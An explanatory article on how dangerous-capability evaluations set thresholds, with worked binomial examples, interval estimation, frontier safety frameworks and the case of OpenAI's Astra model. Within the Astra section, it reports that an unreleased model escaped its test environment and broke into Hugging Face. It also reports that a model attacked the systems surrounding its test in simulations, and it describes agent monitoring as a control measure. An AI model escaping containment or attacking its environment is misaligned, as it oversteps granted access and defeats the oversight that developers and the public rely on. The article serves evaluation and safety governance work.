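# Pass/fail thresholds and confidence sets in dangerous-capability evaluation

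## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and what does a pass mean?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run these tests on their new models, usually before release and sometimes during training, and some government institutes run their own. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system rapidly improving itself. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Evaluation results inform the decision whether a model needs stronger safeguards before its developer releases it or trains it further.

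*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people and helping to build weapons. It proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. This assumption helps explain why evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards before testing it, since a refusal shows little about what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards.

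*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and the same test score can matter a good deal if the user is a novice but very little if the user is a state laboratory that already has the expertise.

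### A cyber test and a biology test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network is one task, meaning a problem given to the model. Each run is an attempt, which succeeds if the model completes every step. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10.

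Biology tests more often involve people. Researchers give one group of non-experts access to a model, give another only the internet, and compare their results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. It also cites a trial of mid-2025 models in which 153 participants carried out work in a laboratory. That trial found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multistage procedure.

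The two biology results don't contradict each other, since writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks. But a finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out an effect too small to detect with 153 people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that a negative result may reflect the design of the experiment, and that a larger sample might reveal a capability that statistical noise had masked.

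### The observed share and the success rate

Three successes in ten attempts is an observed share. The success rate is the long-run share of attempts that would succeed if the evaluator could keep testing forever under the same conditions. Decision-makers want to know this rate, but nobody can observe it.

With ten attempts, the observed success rate can differ widely from the true one. A model whose true success rate is 45 percent will score 3 or fewer out of 10 about 27 percent of the time, and 6 or more about 26 percent of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" is therefore, taken alone, compatible with no improvement. AISI had better evidence of improvement from a different network, "Cooling Tower", which the later version solved in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had solved before.

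Perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because their strength as evidence depends on the number of runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder AISI network, "Zero Energy", which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run while an older one failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed in three out of three runs about half the time, and in thirty out of thirty about once in 800 evaluations.

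A success rate also depends on the test conditions as well as the model. In the Zero Energy tests, Help Net Security notes, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. Both conditions push the rate up. However, a larger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it might have produced more than AISI saw. Such efforts are called elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort used to bring out what a model can do. AISI asked readers to treat its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A low score under weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence that a capability is absent, however many attempts were made.

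*New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample. An evaluator has to say which one is the target quantity, the number that the evaluation is meant to estimate. Neither may match the ability that people discuss. NIST observes that claims about a capability such as mathematical reasoning often rest on a benchmark that measures something narrower, such as accuracy at answering maths problems.

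### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who say that a model "crossed the threshold" may have any of three things in mind, and it matters which.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework (its published policy for severe risks) requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe this level in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That description doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often the model has to succeed.

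A score threshold is the test score someone picks to represent the capability threshold. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum calls choosing this score one of the most challenging parts of the work. Developers may set it at the level of human experts, calibrate it against more realistic simulations where those exist, or ask specialists and add a safety margin. Each method relies on an assumption. Setting the threshold at expert performance, for instance, makes sense only if risk stays acceptable until a novice with a model comes close to expert level.

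A cut-off is the observed count at which the result of a statistical test changes. An evaluator calculates it from the score threshold, the number of attempts and the tolerated error, so it changes with the number of attempts even when the score threshold stays the same. If the score threshold represents the wrong level of ability, calculating the cut-off correctly will not fix that.

### One hundred attempts and a threshold of 10 percent

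Suppose that an evaluator runs 100 independent attempts and that the score threshold is 10 percent. "Independent" means here that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of exactly $k$ successes is then given by the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{100}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{100-k}$$

The obvious rule, passing any model that scores below 10 percent, is unreliable for models whose true rate is near 10 percent. In 100 trials, a model passes with 9 or fewer successes. A model whose true rate is exactly 10 percent should fail, but its probabilities of getting 0 to 9 successes add up to 0.451, so it passes about 45 percent of the time. A model whose true rate is just below 10 percent should pass, but it fails about 55 percent of the time.

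Manufacturers have the same problem when they approve a process by comparing a measured index with a fixed limit. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) puts the chance of approval for a process at the limit at about one half, so the decision there is effectively random. The AI evaluation's pass/fail rule is more reliable farther from its threshold, and it passes a model with a true rate of 15 percent only 5.5 percent of the time.

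The rule can produce two kinds of error. A false clearance is passing a model that is at or above the threshold, and a false alarm is failing a model that is below it. With a fixed number of attempts, moving the cut-off to make one error rarer makes the other more common, so someone has to decide which to limit. Evaluators usually start from a presumption and reject it only if the result would be unlikely if the presumption were true. The significance level, customarily 5 percent, sets how unlikely the result must be. It is the largest probability of rejecting a true presumption that the evaluator will tolerate.

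In a clearing test, the evaluator presumes that the model is at or above the score threshold and passes it only on evidence that it is below. A model with a true rate of 10 percent has a 2.4 percent chance of 4 or fewer successes and a 5.8 percent chance of 5 or fewer. Because 5.8 percent exceeds the 5 percent limit, the test passes a model only at 4 successes or fewer. Models with true rates above 10 percent are even less likely to score that low, so the chance of a false clearance never exceeds 2.4 percent.

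A flagging test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator presumes that the model is at or below the score threshold and fails it only on evidence that it is above. If the true success rate is 10 percent, the probability of 16 or more successes is 4.0 percent, and the probability of 15 or more is 7.3 percent. So the test fails a model that succeeds 16 or more times.

With 5 to 15 successes, neither test rejects its presumption, so an evaluator who sees 7 can neither clear the model nor flag it. If the true rate is exactly 10 percent, about 94 percent of evaluations end in this range.

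A test's power is the probability that it rejects its presumption when the true rate has a stated value that contradicts that presumption. A test can have an acceptable significance level but very little power. The table gives the probability of each verdict for five true rates, computed from the formula above.

| True success rate | Obvious rule passes (9 or fewer) | Clearing test passes (4 or fewer) | Flagging test fails (16 or more) |
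|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% | 94.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 97.2% | 43.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 87.1% |

A model with a 5 percent success rate, half the threshold, passes the clearing test less than half the time. If the developer treats every model that doesn't pass as having failed, the other 56 percent of evaluations of this model are false alarms. The flagging test is about as weak, since it fails to flag a model at 15 percent more than half the time. A "pass" also means something different under each test. Four successes or fewer is positive evidence that the rate is below 10 percent. A model with, say, 14 successes isn't flagged, but this means only that there wasn't enough evidence that its rate is above 10 percent, so reporting the result as a pass tells readers very little. More attempts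 would make both tests more accurate but would take more time and money.

### Reporting a range

The evaluator could report all the success rates that the observed count does not rule out, instead of a verdict. These rates form a confidence set, which here is an interval. After 7 successes in 100 attempts, a standard method that allows a 5 percent error on each side gives an interval from 3.3 to 12.7 percent. The true rate may well be on either side of the threshold.

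The interval's 90 percent confidence level refers to the method's coverage, which is how often the confidence set contains the true rate over repeated evaluations. If many evaluators each ran 100 attempts on a model and each computed an interval by this method, at least 90 percent of the intervals would, in the long run, contain the true rate, whatever that rate was. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 90 percent probability of lying between 3.3 and 12.7 percent. Assigning that probability would require some view of how plausible each rate was before the test.

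An interval that misses the true rate looks no different from one that contains it. If the true rate is 10 percent but the model, by luck, succeeds only 3 times, the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.6 percent. That interval is narrow and lies entirely below the threshold, but it excludes the true rate. A count that low happens in fewer than 1 percent of evaluations. Coverage limits how often intervals miss but gives no way to tell which ones have. That limit holds only if the attempts were independent, and it doesn't account for poor elicitation or badly chosen tasks.

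One can still turn a range into a verdict by comparing it with the threshold. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection for vehicles, compares an interval with a limit on errors and allows three outcomes: the target applies if the whole interval is within the limit, does not apply if the whole interval is beyond it, and is "not determined" otherwise. A "not determined" result supports no claim either way, but the paper warns that the limit may still have been exceeded. Under this rule, seven successes out of 100 would be "not determined".

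The developer with seven successes in a hundred attempts still has to decide whether to add safeguards. Is it better to report those results as a verdict of "not cleared" or as a range of 3.3 to 12.7 percent for the success rate?

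## How do frontier safety frameworks use thresholds?

The developer in that example could compare its seven successes with a numerical threshold, 10 percent. Real developers mostly describe their capability thresholds in words, in published policies for severe risks called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares what the twelve documents commit the companies to do.

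In one account, a good framework contains if-then rules. If a measurable sign of danger reaches a set threshold, the company's safeguards must reach a matching level, and if the company can't manage that, it must pause development or deployment. Because the threshold determines when a rule applies, the rule's value depends on how well the company can tell whether a model has reached it.

The frameworks also have some legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts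 as a violation. Vague thresholds make this harder to settle, because nobody can show that a company ignored a crossed threshold if its framework doesn't specify what counts as crossing it.

OpenAI deals with these laws in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses legal thresholds for computing power. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the size of a training run and give little information about what the model can do. OpenAI's own capability thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

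### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the same condition also applies during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. One reason for the stricter rule is that a very capable model could cause harm from inside the company by taking unauthorised actions.

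A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI calls a score threshold an "indicative threshold", a level of test performance that it chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Reaching this level prompts a closer look by experts but doesn't alone determine whether the model has reached the capability threshold.

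According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Critics of the 2025 version of the framework focused on the safeguards that a crossing triggers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the standard for High "super vague" and finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause about what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a company can relax its requirements in that situation, the safeguards required after a crossing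 depend partly on its competitors as well as the model. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in this way, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

### How Astra reached the Critical level

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. The determination took 25 days from the first public statement to the last, and the wording changed during that time.

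On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Internal evaluations from the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It did not include the evaluation scores in the publication.

OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

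Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An incident in July also prompted the rewrite, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A different, unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Whatever tests lay behind that estimate, the mistake had the same effect as a false clearance, because OpenAI left off a safeguard that the model needed.

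Monitoring takes a lot of computing, so a developer would also like to avoid false alarms. Constantin estimates that the new system requires about 20 percent more computing. It samples every token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

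On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Its evidence came from automated tests and from experts, and the two kinds support the conclusion in different ways.

The main automated result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks from known vulnerabilities. This score is limited evidence about the Critical level because OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen material from the test during training, and because the first Critical condition is about finding previously unknown flaws, not exploiting known ones.

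To deal with the contamination, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. The announcement's text doesn't state the success rate. Even if it did, 20 tasks would leave a wide margin of error. If a model solved 10 of the 20, and the tasks were a random sample from a larger population, the 90 percent confidence interval for its success rate in that population would run from 30 to 70 percent.

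The strongest evidence came from specific exploits rather than a score. While working on the 20 tasks, Astra found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

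A single confirmed success of this kind refutes the claim that a model can't do something at all. No significance level is needed, because a model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed, however many attempts it made. But the first Critical condition requires success across "many" systems, and generalising from one browser and one operating system to "many" relies on expert judgement. The second condition doesn't include that word, and a single well-documented attack could arguably satisfy it. However, OpenAI's announcement describes Astra's abilities in terms close to the first condition, including the word "many", so its claim depends on that expert judgement.

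### "Cannot rule out" and "meets"

In statistical terms, the August and September statements correspond to different tests, not to the same finding at two levels of confidence.

"Cannot rule out" means that a clearing test did not clear the model, and "meets" means that a flagging test flagged it. In the earlier example of 100 attempts and a 10 percent threshold, the evaluator can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold if it succeeds 5 or more times, but needs at least 16 successes to conclude that it has.

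The interval after seven successes includes the threshold, so a crossing is still possible. After sixteen successes, the interval is 10.3 to 23.3 percent, which is entirely above the threshold.

An evaluator who has done little or no testing can truthfully say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in almost any model. The phrase is informative only if the reader knows how thoroughly the evaluator tested the model. To judge that, the reader needs either the number of attempts and the cut-off, or the confidence interval.

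More testing usually turns an inconclusive result into a pass or a fail. With 1,000 independent attempts and the same 10 percent threshold, a model passes the clearing test with 84 or fewer successes and fails the flagging test with 117 or more. The inconclusive range narrows from 5–15 percent of attempts to 8.5–11.6 percent. The flagging test would now fail a model with a true success rate of 15 percent more than 99 percent of the time, whereas with 100 attempts it misses such a model more than half the time.

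OpenAI ran more evaluations in August, and its wording then changed as one would expect from such a calculation if the model really was above the threshold. This is only an analogy, though. Neither the August statement nor the text of the September announcement gives an interval or a cut-off, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence on 7 August was weak or was already strong and OpenAI was wording its statement cautiously.

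The difference mattered less for the safeguards that followed. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, when it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, so it acted as though the model had to be shown to be safe.

After the determination, the main question was whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and OpenAI concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI did publish some rates for the safeguards. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed to induce a model to attack the systems around a test instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual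 safeguards did so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

The framework doesn't specify what refusal rate would be sufficient. If a model refuses 91.5 percent of the time and an attacker can make independent attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 50 percent on the eighth attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, and refusal is only the first layer of protection, since OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for abuse across conversations. Still, the calculation shows that whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on how often people will try.

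OpenAI has since held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons less closely tied to a capability threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. It also describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get it. OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

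### Google, Anthropic and the twofold speed-up

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It combines them with alert thresholds, which are test scores meant to warn evaluators that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. An alert is therefore designed to be a weaker claim than a finding that a model has reached a critical level, much as "cannot rule out" is weaker than "meets".

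Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses critical levels in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also assesses tracked capability levels for weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but it found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

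Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which it defines numerically as a sustained twofold speed-up. The threshold is in version 3 of the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. The policy's other thresholds include two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons.

Putting a number on the threshold makes it more definite, but checking whether research has doubled in speed requires an estimate of how fast it would have gone without the model. No benchmark measures that, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence such as surveys of researchers, records of completed work or experiments on smaller tasks, and each of these sources has its own errors.

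A phrase like "no significant acceleration" can leave open whether a model has doubled the speed of research. Suppose two companies both estimate that a model makes their research 1.3 times as fast. The first has good data and an interval from 0.9 to 1.9, while the second has poor data and an interval from 0.7 to 2.4. Both intervals contain 1, which stands for no change, so both companies could truthfully report no statistically significant acceleration. But only the first has ruled out a doubling. Google may well be using "significant" in its everyday sense of "large", in which case a reader would want to know how large. Readers could use a reported interval to check the result against Google's threshold, Anthropic's or anyone else's.

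Other companies start from the harm instead of the model. Meta's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, lists catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could produce them. One outcome is the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best practice, with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. An evaluator could turn this into a task fairly directly. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are tasks of roughly this kind, although Meta's outcome doesn't include a required success rate.

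xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, did put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's abilities on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. The final framework appeared the following month without them. It is possible that xAI had good reasons, since a threshold that a fairly harmless model exceeds is a badly placed one. But Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't publish the reasons for a change, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a lowering of standards. Having a precise threshold is what made the change noticeable in the first place.

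### How much risk is acceptable?

A company would first need a risk tolerance to choose a score threshold and an error rate in a principled way. A risk tolerance is the largest risk the company is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues looked for risk tolerances in all twelve frameworks and found very little.

They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from earlier work based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 percent for partial treatment with few details, 50 percent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent only for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than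 phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

The overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 percent, and Cohere last with 8 percent. Google DeepMind received 20 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

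Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and thresholds, was the weakest area. OpenAI scored highest, at 28 percent, and even a company that copied the best practice throughout would have scored only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. The frameworks often describe thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. No company published probabilities or severity scores for the risks it had identified.

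The study graded the companies' documents, not their behaviour, so a company with careful internal practices and a short framework would score badly. It also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The researchers say that the scoring involved judgement, and they disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34 percent doesn't apply to version 3.

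The finding about tolerances is more robust than the ranking, because it doesn't depend on small differences between scores. It also has a direct consequence for testing, which an invented example can show. Suppose that a company will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance that a release leads to a certain catastrophe. It believes that a model above its capability threshold, released without extra safeguards, would cause the catastrophe with a probability of 2 percent. If the model really is above the threshold, a clearing test with a 5 percent rate of false clearance leaves a risk of

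$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001,$$

which is just what the company tolerates. If it thinks that the catastrophe would have a probability of 20 percent, the rate of false clearance has to fall to 0.5 percent.

With 100 attempts and a score threshold of 10 percent, this stricter standard lowers the cut-off from 4 successes to 2. A model with a true rate of 2 percent would pass 68 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. Choosing between the two cut-offs requires a stated tolerance, because the usual 5 percent is only a convention.

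Stelling and colleagues argue for an explicit risk tolerance because a company accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down, and others can't examine an unwritten level or notice when it changes. A company might reply that nobody knows whether the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent or 20 percent, so the calculation would give a false impression of precision. This objection has some merit. Stelling and colleagues accept that AI risk management is young and that companies may have practical reasons for keeping their discretion, and they allow qualitative tolerances, such as a described scenario, for some of their criteria.

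### Shared limits based on perplexity

All of these frameworks test for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10 percent for its efforts to identify new kinds of risk. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a type of threshold that doesn't need a list of dangers, arguing that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

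Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator takes text that the model hasn't seen, goes through it token by token, and records the probability $q_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which for $N$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i .$$

The perplexity is $e^{L}$. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions and better compression, because a good predictor needs to store less information to reproduce a text. Pachocki regards training a better compressor as the main source of new abilities in AI.

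The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the values he disclosed. The last two columns below follow from the formula. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or development | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
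| GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Model that began to solve long-standing maths problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what the abilities in the last row will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them. His best argument for the measure is that a dangerous-capability evaluation can miss an ability nobody thought to test, while a limit on perplexity would stop a developer at an agreed point whatever new abilities emerged.

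Under a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One candidate milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling.

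Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. The first is that developers use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's values come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, which other companies presumably can't use. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it reflects no difference in ability. A shared limit would need a common text and a common unit, such as loss per character.

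He also accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It can mislead even as a measure of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because a model that becomes more confident must also become sufficiently more accurate to improve its score. For example, one model chooses between two options, is right 90 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 90 percent. Its log-perplexity is 0.33. A second model is right 93 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9 percent, and its log-perplexity is 0.48. The second model is more accurate but scores worse because confident mistakes greatly increase log-perplexity.

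The third weakness is probably the most serious for a safety limit. Perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable but leaves the score unchanged. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have detected almost nothing while OpenAI developed its reasoning models. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with "other measurements", and on this evidence a safety limit would have to rely heavily on them.

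Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The expected loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and the part that comes from the model's own errors:

$$\text{loss}=\text{entropy of the text}+\text{excess loss of the model}.$$

If the unavoidable loss is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has halved its excess loss. If it is 0.40, the same improvement removes only a quarter of the excess. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to go with larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the unavoidable loss, so evenly spaced limits would not correspond to equal increases in ability.

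The measure has a statistical advantage over most capability tests because a long text supplies many observations. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2 (an assumed figure), the standard error would be 0.002 for a million independent tokens and 0.02 for ten thousand. The larger error is as wide as the whole range from 0.68 to 0.70. Tokens from the same file aren't independent, so the real error would be larger still. This matters for OpenAI's figures because, as thezvi notes, the company acknowledges having little held-out data. thezvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

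Outside OpenAI, the reaction was mixed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief, who says different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki had already conceded weaknesses that overlap with both objections. Deciding where to set the limit is harder because, as he admits, it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and measuring perplexity precisely can't establish that relationship.

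OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity as one of several common benchmarks. That would also require a score threshold for "reliably", and developers would have to estimate, from a limited number of tests, how often their monitors miss something.

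## How is a confidence set built from tests?

A clearing test compares the result of an evaluation with one success rate, the score threshold. The evaluator can build a confidence set by running a similar test for every other possible rate and collecting the rates that the tests don't reject. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this construction in 1937.

At the time, scientists usually reported an estimate plus or minus its standard error, and readers assumed the true value was probably in that range. Neyman wanted limits with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value. The true value is fixed, so he attached the guarantee to the limits, which vary from one experiment to the next. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance whose bank has the same probability of winning whatever the gambler bets on. The gambler's bet corresponds to the unknown true value,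 and the bank wins if the limits contain it.

The guarantee also holds across different problems. If an institute evaluates a thousand models, each on a different set of tasks, and computes a valid 95 percent interval each time, about 950 or more of the intervals should contain the true rate.

### From acceptance regions to a confidence set

For an evaluation with 100 attempts, the construction works like this:

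1. Before the evaluation, consider every possible success rate $p_0$ from 0 to 100 percent.
2. For each rate, choose an acceptance region $A(p_0)$, which is a set of counts with a total probability of at least 95 percent if the true rate is $p_0$.
3. Run the evaluation and record the number of successes, $x$.
4. Keep every rate whose acceptance region contains $x$.

The table shows acceptance regions for seven rates. Each region comes from a clearing test of one rate, so it excludes only counts that would be surprisingly low for that rate.

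| Hypothesised rate | Counts that reject it | Acceptance region | Probability of the region | Kept after 4 successes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 0–100 | 100% | yes |
| 3% | 0 | 1–100 | 95.2% | yes |
| 5% | 0–1 | 2–100 | 96.3% | yes |
| 8% | 0–3 | 4–100 | 96.3% | yes |
| 9% | 0–4 | 5–100 | 95.3% | no |
| 10% | 0–4 | 5–100 | 97.6% | no |
| 20% | 0–13 | 14–100 | 95.3% | no |

After 4 successes, the evaluator keeps 8 percent as a possible success rate and rejects 9 percent. Testing the rates in between gives a boundary of 8.9 percent, so the confidence set runs from 0 to 8.9 percent.

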